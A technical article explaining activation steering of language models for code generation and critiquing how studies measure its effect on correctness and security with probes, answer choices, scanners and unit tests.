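# Measuring whether an internal intervention changed a language model's code quality

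## What a code-steering experiment does and what it claims

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers inside the model while it runs. The researcher leaves the model's weights and the prompt unchanged, picks a direction in the space of those internal numbers, and adds some multiple of it at one or more points in the computation. Early work applied the method to traits such as sentiment, truthfulness and refusal. More recently, several groups have applied it to models that write programs, and they report code that works more often, has fewer security holes or is easier to read. Whether these results hold up depends a good deal on the instrument, meaning the method used to score each piece of generated code.

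### How a model produces a program

A language model handles text as tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). In code, a token may be a keyword, a bracket or part of a variable name. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the program is complete.

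At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should yield the same program. At higher temperatures it samples tokens at random, so two runs on one prompt can produce different programs even without steering. A difference between steered and unsteered code may therefore come from sampling. Code is also brittle. If the model names a broken hash function instead of a sound one, that one choice makes the program insecure, and every later token builds on it.

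Inside the model, each token position carries a vector, a long list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta that turns up in several of these experiments, the list has 4,096 entries. These values are the activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. The model passes the vectors through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B), and each layer computes two corrections and adds them on. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), simplified to words:

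new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is called the residual stream. The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, 32 per layer in Llama-3.1-8B. A head brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, while the feed-forward part works on one position at a time. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel that every component takes its input from and adds its result to. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by another matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes that last step formally.

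Layers change the residual stream only by adding to it, so an experimenter can add a vector to it too. If the vector is added at layer 13, every later layer computes what it adds from the altered total.

### Building a steering vector and adding it

The usual recipe begins with pairs of examples. Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026), in *Many Repairs, One Direction*, built 48,000 pairs of programs in which both members do the same job and differ in a single cryptographic decision. One Python program computes a digest of a message with SHA-1, for instance, and its twin uses SHA-256. The researchers run both through the model, record the activations at a chosen layer, average them over the program and subtract. Over many examples this gives the steering vector:

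v = mean(good) − mean(bad)

With matched pairs, averaging the individual differences gives the same result as subtracting one average from the other. Features the two sides share, such as the programming language and the task, cancel out. What remains should be the difference between good and bad code, but it may also include anything else that differed. If the secure examples were longer on average, or had more comments, then v encodes those differences too. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* that a hand-built set of contrasts can bring in unwanted concepts.

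Using more pairs reduces noise but doesn't remove a bias that all the pairs share. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), the source of the version of the method most people now use, replaced a single pair of prompts with hundreds to reduce this noise. Wendlinger's team found that adding pairs beyond 50 hardly changed their security vector.

During generation the researcher then changes the activation x at the chosen place:

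x ← x + αv

Here α is the steering strength. At zero the model runs as usual; a positive value pushes it toward the good examples, and a negative value pushes it toward the bad ones. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains the method's appeal: it usually needs less data than fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), leaves the parameters unchanged, and adds very little computation at run time.

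The formula leaves several decisions open, including where to add the vector and at which tokens. Experimenters can add it to a whole layer's residual stream or to the output of a few attention heads. Contrastive activation addition steers every position after the prompt and none within it, while Wendlinger and colleagues steer the prompt as well.

The unit of α also varies between papers. The size of the push is α times the length of v, so a strength of 1 in one paper and 29 in another don't show which push was bigger. Lu and colleagues scale every steering vector to length one before using it. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, divide each component by its standard deviation, so α is roughly the number of standard deviations of normal activity. Wendlinger's group add the plain difference of means with α = 1.

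Lu and colleagues compared the activation differences for 40 combinations of language and misuse type, and the longest were 14 to 22 times as long as the shortest, depending on the model. A plain average therefore mostly reflects the few kinds of repair that move the activations a lot. To avoid this, their method scales the difference for every repair to the same length before looking for a common direction.

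### Steering along an SAE feature

There is a second way to get a direction, and it uses the labels "good" and "bad" at a different stage. It starts from the idea of superposition: a model seems to represent more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, by giving them directions that overlap. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) offers this as the hypothesised reason why single neurons respond to unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that researchers train to pull the overlapping directions apart. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the original vector by adding up one fixed direction for each entry that is not zero. The training objective balances two things:

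loss = squared rebuilding error + λ × number of active entries

A larger λ results in fewer active entries. An SAE feature is an entry together with its decoder direction, and ideally it represents one thing a person could name.

Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, so most groups use one that is already trained. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released SAEs from Google DeepMind for all layers of two of the Gemma 2 models. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, use these SAEs to study code. To steer, they add α times the decoder direction of one chosen feature, which is the same arithmetic as before with the decoder direction in place of v.

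An SAE is trained without labels for correct code, so the researcher searches its fixed set of directions for the feature that is active more often on good examples than on bad ones. Even the best match may be poor. A difference of means is computed specifically for the concept from the good and bad examples, but it can also capture any other differences between them. It seems hard to predict which method will steer the model more cleanly, and neither guarantees that steering will improve any code.

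### What "better code" can mean

The international standard for software quality, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), ties quality to the goals of a product's stakeholders, including members of the public whom the system affects. It divides product quality into nine characteristics, according to *ISO 25010*, an online guide to the standard, which lists functionality, performance, security and maintainability among the needs to be met. Steering experiments have dealt with three parts of quality as the standard describes it.

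A program is functionally correct if it does what the task requires. The standard's nearest term is functional suitability, which arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010* defines as the degree to which a product's functions meet stated and implied needs under specified conditions. A unit test (a small program that runs the code on a given input and checks the answer) can miss implied needs because it only covers needs that somebody wrote down.

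A program is secure if an attacker cannot make it do something it should not. Researchers usually look for security weaknesses with a scanner, a tool such as CodeQL that analyses source code without running it. They classify the weaknesses using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard numbered list of types of software weakness.

Readability and maintainability describe how easily the next person can understand or change the code. *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (2026) adds three readability vectors at once and also checks whether correctness changes as a side effect.

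Code is often good in one of these respects and bad in another. Wendlinger's team show a web handler that builds a database query by pasting the user's text straight into the command. It works on ordinary input and would pass a test that used such input, but it also lets an attacker rewrite the query. A file that contains only comments has no vulnerabilities but does nothing. A correct, secure function with one-letter variable names can be very hard to maintain.

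One could still weight the three and add them into a single number, but the result would depend on the weights. A payment server needs far more security than a throwaway script that never touches outside input. Under the standard, the stakeholders' goals determine what to measure, so it gives no set of weights that would suit both programs. Tests also have a clear pass or fail result, while there is no agreed threshold for readable code, and adding the two together hides which one changed.

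### Four claims in "the knob works"

When somebody says that a steering vector works on code, they may be claiming any of the following.

1. The output changed.
2. The quality that the researchers were aiming at rose.
3. Other qualities did not fall by as much.
4. The change is due to the concept in the vector, and an arbitrary disturbance of the same size would not have produced it.

It is easy to show that an intervention changed a model's output, and some experiments set out to show only that. *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) steers three open-weight code models toward a particular programming language or library when the prompt asks for neither. An LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade the output, labels whether the code fits the target. The paper lists as a limitation that these labels do not fully measure correctness or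 quality, and adds that stronger steering can make the output worse. The evidence supports the paper's claim that steering changes the style of the code, but it does not show that the code is better.

Showing that steering raised the intended quality requires a measure of that quality and a paired comparison of steered and unsteered code written for the same tasks. Many tasks give the same result either way, so only the tasks whose result changed are evidence of the effect's direction. There may be few of these even in a large benchmark.

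The claim about side effects needs at least one more measurement. Wendlinger and colleagues argue that steering toward security can change other properties of the code, because the computation after the addition is nonlinear and concepts relate to each other in complicated ways. They conclude that anyone who steers for security also has to check whether the code still parses and works. The phrase "by as much" also involves a value judgement. If steering removes vulnerabilities from five programs in a hundred and breaks five others, whether that is a gain depends on how much harm a broken program does compared with a breach, which no benchmark measures.

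The last claim is that the score rose because the vector carries information about code quality. Adding any large enough vector changes the programs a model writes. The model will then pass some tasks by luck that it used to fail, especially if it was failing most of them. It may also write less code, which leaves a scanner less to flag. So the score can rise even if the vector carries no information about quality. The standard check is to add a control direction, which is a random or irrelevant vector of the same size.

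Reversing the sign is a weaker check. If v represents security, subtracting it should make the code less secure. But the same would happen if v represented length or caution and that property was correlated with security in the examples.

A developer who only wants better programs doesn't need the claim about cause to be true, provided the gain is real and repeats on new tasks (though if a random vector does equally well, the work of collecting pairs was wasted). The claim does have to be true for a researcher to conclude that the model has an internal representation of secure code and that steering uses it.

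### Three experiments that recur

Together, Tahimic and Cheng, Wendlinger's group, and Yan and Yao cover most of the instruments in use. Their designs differ in nearly every respect.

| | Tahimic and Cheng | Wendlinger and colleagues | Yan and Yao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Functional correctness | Security | Security and functional correctness |
| Models | Gemma-2-2b | Six models, 7 to 16 billion parameters | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct |
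| Direction | One SAE feature | One difference of means | Two differences of means per weakness |
| Place | Layer 16 | One layer per model, mostly 12 or 13 | Selected attention heads |
| Tasks | MBPP, 1,000 Python problems, 40% of them for analysis | CodeGuard+, 91 prompts, 34 CWEs | SecCodePLT, 274 questions, five CWEs |
| Instrument for function | Unit tests | Unit tests | GPT-4.1 as judge |
| Instrument for security | None | CodeQL and Sonar | CodeQL |

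Tahimic and Cheng give the model a problem description, three test cases and a line that invites a solution. A program counts as correct if it passes all three tests, so the prompt includes the tests used for scoring. Temperature is zero. They use half of the problems to choose the feature and a tenth to set the steering strength, α. They record activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model generates any code, and discard features that are active on more than 2% of a sample of general text. They rank the rest by a separation score, which is the share of correct cases in which the feature is active minus the share of incorrect cases in which it is active. The highest score across all 26 layers is 0.221, where perfect separation would be 1. The outcome measures are the correction rate (the share of failing solutions that steering makes pass) and the corruption rate (the share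 of passing solutions that it makes fail). As a control, they steer at the same α with a feature that does not distinguish correct from incorrect code at all.

Wendlinger and colleagues derive the vector from a multiple-choice question. They show the model a vulnerable snippet and its corrected version, marked (A) and (B), and ask it to choose one. They append each answer in turn, record the activations, and subtract the insecure answer's activations from the secure answer's. They shuffle the order so that the secure snippet is (A) about half the time. They steer at the layer where adding the vector changes the most answers. The vector therefore comes from choosing between finished programs, but they use it to steer the writing of new ones. The pairs are all in Python, while the benchmark also contains C and C++. They run each model at α = 1, 0 and −1, with ten repetitions at temperature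 0.4, and count a program as insecure if either scanner flags it. A second benchmark, CWEval, covers five languages and tests security by running the code.

Yan and Yao make their examples from the model's own output. They sample ten programs for each task, label them with CodeQL, and match safe programs with vulnerable ones from the same prompt. For a second vector, which represents correctness, they contrast safe, correct programs with safe, incorrect ones to hold security constant. They use about 400 of these pairs per weakness on Llama.

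The method selects attention heads by setting each head's output to zero in turn and measuring how much this shifts the model's preference for the safe program over the vulnerable one. The heads with the largest effect receive the safety vector. The heads for the correctness vector come from a separate ranking, and each vector has its own strength. There are 70 questions on path traversal (CWE-022), where an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder, and 51 each on cross-site scripting, code injection, faulty certificate checks and unsafe deserialization.

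In this design, CodeQL both labels the examples used to derive the safety vector and scores the steered programs. If CodeQL consistently misses a kind of vulnerability, the vector can reflect that error and the score will not reveal it. Wendlinger's group took their labels from an existing collection of vulnerable and corrected snippets, so they at least did not use their scanners to make the vector. Yan and Yao rely mainly on the GPT-4.1 judge for correctness, and they check it against unit tests for the three weaknesses where the benchmark has them.

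All these models are small by current standards. Steering needs access to the activations during generation, which commercial interfaces do not offer. Yan and Yao leave open whether the same pattern of heads would appear in a model of 70 billion parameters or in a closed frontier system.

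## Scores read from the model itself: probes and answer choices

The easiest way to test a steering vector is to read scores from the model's internal numbers, which doesn't require the model to write any code. One method uses a probe, a small classifier trained to tell good code from bad using only the model's activations. The other offers the model two programs and checks whether steering changes which one it picks. Both methods help researchers decide where to steer, but neither shows that steering changes the code the model writes.

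### What a probe can show

A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation vector x by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w · x + b

A score above zero means "safe", say, and a score below zero means "vulnerable". Yan and Yao trained one such probe for every layer and every attention head of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, separately for each of their five weaknesses. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of a program, so these probes read code that already exists. On the fifth of the pairs held back from training, the layer probes were right 71% to 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. (They also kept whichever version of each probe did best on that same fifth, which flatters the figures a little.)

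So the activations contain information about security, but the model may not use it when it writes code. Wendlinger and colleagues compared the activations at each token of a password-hashing function with their security vector. The activations pointed away from the vector in a version that used the broken MD5 hash and toward it in a sound version. From this and similar readings, they conclude that models often represent a flaw internally and write it anyway. If they are right, a change in the internal signal doesn't imply a change in the code.

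Using a probe to grade steering has a further problem, which is plain arithmetic. Adding αv to the activations gives:

new score = w · (x + αv) + b = old score + α(w · v)

If the probe's weight vector w and the added vector v both point from bad code toward good, then w · v is positive, and adding v at any positive strength raises the score for every input. The score rises by the same amount even if the model then prints the same digit 400 times. Reading the probe at a later layer only partly fixes this, because the added vector stays in the running sum unless some later layer cancels it.

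The direction that best detects a property may also be a poor one for steering. Yan and Yao steered with the probe's weights w instead of the difference of means, at the same layer and nominal strength. For all five weaknesses, CodeQL flagged more programs with w than with the difference of means. For unsafe deserialization, it flagged 64.7% of programs without steering, 58.8% with w and 39.2% with the difference of means.

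### A detector that flags nearly everything

Tahimic and Cheng built a detector for code that will fail, and their main reported result for it is an F1 score of 0.821. The detector is a single SAE feature at layer 19, different from the feature they steer with. They chose it by t-statistic, which is the difference between the feature's average activations on failed and passed problems, divided by the standard error of that difference. The detector flags a problem when the feature's activation is above a threshold.

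Two ratios go into F1:

precision = flagged programs that really fail ÷ all flagged programs

recall = flagged programs that really fail ÷ all programs that fail

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The detector's precision is 0.703 and its recall is 0.985. Tahimic and Cheng report rates without the underlying counts, so the counts below are calculated from the published rates. A split of 272 failed and 116 passed problems reproduces the detector's precision and recall, the model's 29.9% pass rate, and the rates at which steering fixed and broke solutions. The total of 388 is slightly below 400, which is 40% of 1,000 problems.

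| | Program failed | Program passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 268 | 113 | 381 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 272 | 116 | 388 |

The detector flags 381 of the 388 problems. The probability that a program is incorrect is 70.1% overall and 70.3% if the detector flags it. Labelling every program incorrect would give a recall of 1, a precision of 0.701 and an F1 of 0.824, which is slightly higher than the detector's F1.

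This happens because F1 doesn't count working programs that were correctly left unflagged. If a share p of the programs fail, flagging every program as failing gives an F1 of 2p ÷ (1 + p), which is high when most programs fail. An F1 score means little unless it is compared with that baseline.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failing program gets a higher detector score than a randomly chosen passing one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tahimic and Cheng report an AUROC of about 0.6. The feature carries some information and might be useful at a higher threshold, but 0.6 is too low for a reliable detector.

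The same comparison undermines Tahimic and Cheng's inference that the model represents errors as anomalies and has no matching representation of correctness. They base this on the F1 of only 0.504 for a second feature, meant to detect correct code. But only 29.9% of programs pass, so labelling every program correct scores 0.460. The feature therefore beats its baseline, which the error detector does not. On the reconstructed counts, it marks 265 programs as correct, 96 of them rightly. Of the 123 it leaves unmarked, 103 (84%) fail. This makes it more informative about errors than the error detector, though it catches only 103 of the 272 failures. The apparent asymmetry seems to come mostly from how often Gemma-2-2b fails.

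In two of the paper's robustness checks, flagging every program as incorrect could score about as well as the error detector. After instruction tuning, the detector's F1 is 0.772, which Tahimic and Cheng count as reliable because it is above 0.75. The tuned model passes 38.4% of problems, so flagging everything would score 0.762, which is also above 0.75. As they raise the sampling temperature from 0 to 1.4, F1 rises from 0.821 to 0.986. Flagging everything would also score 0.986 if 97% of the programs failed, and high temperatures do make programs fail more often, so the rise needn't mean that detection improved.

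False alarms are most damaging to the practical proposals. Tahimic and Cheng suggest using the detector to alert developers, and to steer only when it predicts an error, so that working programs are left alone. At the reported threshold, the detector would flag 98% of programs for review, and selective steering would still apply steering to 113 of the 116 programs that worked.

The detector also runs before the model has written anything, so at best it identifies tasks that the model tends to fail. It can't compare two programs written for the same task, which is necessary to judge the effect of steering.

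### Heads that carry the information and heads that affect the output

Yan and Yao tested directly whether a good probe score marks a part of the model that matters. For each weakness they took the 256 attention heads with the most accurate probes, out of 1,024, and compared each head's probe rank with the causal effect that they use to choose heads for steering. That effect is the change, when they switch the head off, in the model's preference for safe code:

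preference = log-likelihood of the safe program − log-likelihood of the vulnerable program

Here the researchers supply both programs token by token, and the model only assigns probabilities to the tokens. Each log-likelihood is averaged over the program's tokens, so a longer program is not penalised for its length. If switching off a head lowers the model's preference for the safe program, the head was promoting safe code.

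A head's rank by probe accuracy was almost unrelated to this causal effect. Spearman's ρ, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1, was within 0.072 of zero for every weakness. The head with the largest effect ranked somewhere between about 65th and 250th by probe accuracy, so steering only the top few dozen heads would have missed it.

The result covers only the top quarter of heads by probe accuracy, and a correlation can be weaker within a selected group than across the whole. For path traversal, no head's probe reached 65% accuracy, so the ranking there sorts heads that barely differ in accuracy. Yan and Yao also correlated rank with the signed effect. If accurate heads had large effects in both directions, some promoting safe code and some vulnerable code, these would cancel and ρ would still be near zero. The test does rule out the assumption that the most accurate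 heads are the ones that push toward safety.

They then added the same kind of vector to either the heads with the best probes or the heads with the largest causal effects, and had the steered model write programs. The table gives the share of programs in which CodeQL flagged the weakness.

| Weakness | Unsteered | Heads chosen by probe | Heads chosen by causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9% | 34.3% | 27.1% |
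| Cross-site scripting | 54.9% | 52.9% | 17.6% |
| Code injection | 51.0% | 45.1% | 33.3% |
| Faulty certificate checks | 5.9% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7% | 23.5% | 19.6% |

Averaged over the five, choosing heads by probe lowered the rate by 8.8 points, and choosing them by causal effect lowered it by 20.8. This 12-point gap is smaller than the 14.6 points given in the paper's introduction, a figure that matches the table only if the certificate checks category is excluded. Most of the 12-point gap comes from cross-site scripting. For unsafe deserialization, choosing by probe worked nearly as well as choosing by causal effect.

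The two columns don't use matched strengths, either. Yan and Yao report each method at the strength that gave it the best combined score for security and correctness, which for cross-site scripting was 1 for the probe heads and 2 for the causal heads. On path traversal, code injection and deserialization, far fewer programs from the causal heads passed the GPT-4.1 judge. The causal ranking seems to find heads with more influence over what CodeQL flags, but it is less clear whether the code is better overall.

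The causal ranking is also an internal score, because it comes from the probabilities the model assigns to programs supplied to it. We can trust it somewhat here only because Yan and Yao then generated code and scanned it.

### Choosing between two finished programs

An answer choice is closer to behaviour than a probe, because the model has to output something. Wendlinger and colleagues use answer choices for what they call a sanity check. They reuse the two-option questions that produced their security vector, add or subtract the vector at one layer at a time, and count how often the model switches between the secure and the insecure snippet. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering changed a sizeable share of the choices at layers 13 to 15 and had little effect in early or late layers. Subtracting the vector changed more choices than adding it, so they conclude that pushing a model toward vulnerable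 code is easier than pushing it toward secure code.

This check is worth running because it can fail. If the vector had not changed any of the model's choices, there would have been little reason to continue. But passing it is weak evidence about programming. In one of the questions, the secure option passes the user's input to a system command as a separate argument, and the insecure option pastes it into a command string. The prompt contains both programs, and the model only has to answer with a letter. When it writes code, it has to produce the secure version itself, over as many as 400 tokens, with valid syntax and in a program that works. A model might well pick the right snippet from a pair and still be unable, or unlikely, to write it.

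The test also favours the vector. Wendlinger and colleagues built the vector from these same questions, so the test measures only whether it works on them.

The paper's free-generation results show that answer-choice scores can differ widely from the quality of the code a model writes. On the two-option questions, subtracting the vector from Llama-3.1-8B had a stronger effect than adding it and predicted a large loss, but that loss didn't appear in the model's code. On the CodeGuard+ benchmark, 49.7% of the unsteered model's programs passed their tests and neither scanner flagged them. This figure was 52.9% with the vector added and 50.6% with it subtracted. Subtraction did lower the figure on four of the other five models, by 7.1 points on Mistral, so the vector can affect the code a model writes.

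### Inputs that move the wrong way

Many studies of steering on ordinary text record something finer than the chosen answer. They take the logits, which are the token scores that go into the softmax function, and compute:

m = logit of the wanted answer − logit of the unwanted answer

Steering can raise m, the wanted answer's logit minus the unwanted answer's, without changing the model's output. With only two possible answers, the probability of the wanted one is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m)). If steering raises m from −4 to −1, that probability rises from about 2% to 27%, but a model that always picks the more probable answer still gives the unwanted one.

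An average of m can hide inputs on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured m separately for each input in 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions on general text, mostly about a model's persona and attitudes. In every dataset, steering lowered m on some inputs when it should have raised it. They call these inputs anti-steerable, and in several datasets almost half the inputs were of this kind.

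Part of the variation came from the answer format. In some datasets the vector worked better when the wanted answer was (A), and in others when it was (B), although Tan and colleagues had shuffled the letters so that each was the wanted answer equally often. Shuffling keeps the letter out of the average vector, but the model can still be easier to steer toward one letter than the other. Wendlinger and colleagues shuffle their two snippets in the same way, so their flip counts could contain this bias too. Reporting the flips separately for each letter would show whether they do.

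Tan and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, both old models now. A follow-up by Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, supports their main finding on the Llama model. Braun and colleagues tried seven ways of prompting for the examples used to build the vector, on 36 of these multiple-choice datasets. All seven raised m on average, but m still moved the wrong way on about a third of inputs, and that share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. They also cite *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres and colleagues, 2024) among the works that found steering unreliable or even counterproductive.

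They also found that vectors made from the same examples with different prompts steered about equally well, even though they often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). A good answer-choice score therefore doesn't show that a researcher has found the one direction that represents the concept. Steering had larger and more consistent effects on datasets where the activations for the two answers were well separated along the vector, so separation, which is roughly what a probe measures, seems to help predict which behaviours are worth trying to steer.

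Both studies list their reliance on multiple-choice questions as a limitation, and neither involves programming, so the one-third figure doesn't estimate how often steering makes code worse. The need to look at individual cases still applies to code. There, an input that moves the wrong way is a task the model solved before steering and now fails, and finding those tasks requires running the programs.

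## Unit tests: solutions fixed and solutions broken

Of the methods in use, unit tests come closest to measuring functional correctness, because the score depends on what the program does. Steering can fix failing solutions and break passing ones, so an experiment needs to count both. A study that counts only the fixes can report a gain when fewer solutions pass overall.

### From test results to pass@k

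Benchmarks normally count a program as correct only if it passes every test for its task. The usual summary is pass@k, which *daVinci-LLM* (2026) defines as the probability that at least one of k generated samples passes all the unit tests. To estimate it, a researcher draws n programs for a task, where n is at least k, and counts the number c that pass. The standard estimator, which *ACES* (2026) describes, averages over random subsets of k programs. A subset contains no success only if all its members come from the n − c failures, so:

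pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

If 3 of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.3, the share that pass. There are 252 ways to choose five programs from the ten, and 21 contain only failing programs, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

A large k in pass@k favors varied attempts, and disturbing the model makes its attempts more varied. Suppose an unsteered model solves one task in all ten attempts and another in none, so that pass@1 and pass@5 are both 0.5. Under steering, it solves the first task five times and the second twice. Pass@1 falls to 0.35, while pass@5 rises to 0.89. A developer who uses the model's first program is worse off despite the higher pass@5. Tahimic and Cheng avoid this problem by generating one program per task at temperature zero, so their pass@1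 is the share of tasks solved.

A pass means only that the program gave the expected output on the tested inputs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which ChatGPT had to write a function that returns the common elements of two lists in sorted order. The function sorted the elements and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. It passed all the tests for that problem in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems, but failed an extra test in which both lists were [6, 8, 1].

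A failure isn't conclusive either, because the test itself may be wrong. MBPP, the benchmark of short Python problems that Tahimic and Cheng use, has 974 tasks with three tests each. EvalPlus, a benchmark project that grew out of work by Liu and colleagues, ranks models on only 399 of these tasks, which people have checked by hand for errors such as wrong tests. If a test is wrong, a correct program fails it, and steering can "fix" the program only by making it return the wrong answer that the test requires. Tahimic and Cheng appear to have used all 974 tasks.

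### Eleven fixed, seventeen broken

Tahimic and Cheng steered Gemma-2-2b along one SAE feature at a strength of 29. Steering made 4.04% of the failing solutions pass (the correction rate) and 14.66% of the passing solutions fail (the corruption rate). With the counts of 272 failing and 116 passing solutions worked out earlier from their percentages, the result looks like this:

| | Passes with steering | Fails with steering | Total |
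|---|---|---|---|
| Passed without steering | 99 | 17 | 116 |
| Failed without steering | 11 | 261 | 272 |
| Total | 110 | 278 | 388 |

The pass rate falls from 29.9% to 28.4%, but at least one of the eleven fixes is a real improvement. For a task that asked how often each character occurs in a string, the unsteered program returned a dictionary with a zero for every character, while the steered one looped over the string and counted.

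Tahimic and Cheng note that the corruption rate is nearly four times the correction rate. That is true of the rates, but they are shares of two groups of very different size, and in programs the ratio is 17 to 11. To get the effect on the pass rate, each rate needs to be weighted by the size of its group:

change in pass rate = (1 − p) × correction rate − p × corruption rate

where p is the pass rate before steering. Here that gives 2.8 − 4.4, a loss of about 1.5 percentage points. The same two rates would give a gain of 2.2 points for a model that starts at a pass rate of 10%, and the break-even point is 21.6%. So a correction rate can't be interpreted without the corruption rate and the starting pass rate.

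In the instruction-tuned version of the model, which passes 38.4% of problems, steering with the same feature at the same strength corrects 2.93% of the failures. Tahimic and Cheng take this as evidence that the mechanism still works after tuning, but they report no corruption rate for the tuned model. If steering broke more than 4.7% of its passing solutions, the tuned model's pass rate would fall too.

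They call the corrections statistically significant (p < 0.001), based on a one-tailed binomial test against a baseline of 0%. The baseline is the unsteered model compared with itself. At temperature zero the model writes the same programs each time, so this comparison can't show any fixes or breakages. The null hypothesis is therefore that the chance of a fix is zero, and a single fix among the 272 failures would refute it.

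Almost any disturbance will pass such a test, because a few failures will turn into passes by chance. In the same study, deleting an irrelevant feature from the model's weights fixed 5.5% of the failures, more than steering did. The test also leaves out the 17 broken solutions. It shows only that steering changed the output.

A paired test asks the more useful question, and it uses only the 28 results that changed. If steering made no difference to the pass rate overall, each of those 28 would be as likely to be a break as a fix, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 17, in either direction, is then:

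p = 2 × [C(28, 0) + C(28, 1) + … + C(28, 11)] ÷ 2²⁸ ≈ 0.35

This is the exact form of McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results. A p-value of 0.35 means the data are quite compatible with no overall effect. They don't establish that steering made the model worse, and they give no support to the idea that it made the model better. With 28 changes, a significant improvement at the conventional 0.05 threshold would have required at least 20 fixes and at most 8 breaks.

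A different strength might have given a better balance between solutions fixed and solutions broken. Tahimic and Cheng searched for the strength with the highest correction rate, which does not account for broken solutions.

### One number for harm and benefit

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, propose a side effect ratio (SER) that puts the two counts together:

SER = answers that got worse ÷ all answers that got worse or better

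At 0.5, steering does as much harm as good. For Tahimic and Cheng's experiment the ratio is 17/28, or 0.61.

CorrSteer is a method for choosing which SAE features to steer. It records which features are active while the model writes its answers and picks those whose activity correlates most with correct answers. It then sets the steering strength to the feature's average activation on correct answers. The CorrSteer paper tests the method on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8B, but not on a coding benchmark.

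The ratio is most useful where two methods reach similar accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Cho and colleagues steered one feature in each layer of Gemma-2-2b and compared the result with fine-tuning:

| | Accuracy | Got better | Got worse | SER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52.2% | | | |
| CorrSteer, one feature per layer | 55.5% | 697 | 182 | 0.21 |
| Fine-tuning | 55.8% | 1,616 | 1,108 | 0.41 |

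Going by accuracy, the two methods are nearly the same. But fine-tuning ruined about six times as many answers on the way.

The results were much worse on GSM8K, a set of multi-step math word problems. The average ratio ranged from 0.57 to 0.74 across the variants of CorrSteer, so steering broke more answers than it fixed. Contrastive activation addition, the difference-of-means method, broke 722 answers and fixed none. Cho and colleagues attribute the higher ratios on longer answers to steering effects that accumulate over many tokens. Programs are also long, and one wrong token can ruin them, so GSM8K is probably a better guide to code than MMLU.

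The ratio says nothing about the size of the effect. A method that improves one answer and spoils none has a perfect SER of 0 and is nearly useless. The number of changed results has to go with it:

net change = (1 − 2 × SER) × number of results that got worse or better

For the 28 changed programs, this gives −6. SER also depends on the starting pass rate, since a model that fails nearly everything has few working solutions to break. The full two-by-two table of results avoids both problems and takes little more space.

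### Steering only when an error is predicted

Tahimic and Cheng read the damage as an argument for selective steering, with their error detector as the trigger, but they don't test this.

A perfect detector would keep all 11 fixes and avoid all 17 breaks, raising the pass rate from 29.9% to 32.7%. The paper's detector flags nearly every problem, so it would achieve almost none of that gain. If the breaks are spread evenly over the passing solutions, 16 or 17 of the 17 breaks would still happen.

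To test the idea, a researcher could fix the detector's threshold and the steering strength on one set of tasks and then run a new set in four ways:

- without steering
- with steering on every task
- with steering only on the tasks that the detector flags
- with steering on the same number of tasks, picked at random

If the detector is useful, steering the tasks it flags should beat steering random ones in a paired comparison. It should also beat generating a second program for each flagged task without steering, since a retry takes much less work and also fixes some failures.

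A developer who has unit tests doesn't need a detector. They could run the tests and steer only when a program fails, so no passing program would break. But the tests would then be part of the method, and a fair score would need other tests that weren't used to choose the program.

### Prompts that contain the scoring tests

Tahimic and Cheng use the same tests in both roles. Their prompt shows the three assertions (lines of code that state what a call should return) that later score the program, so a program could pass by returning only the three listed results.

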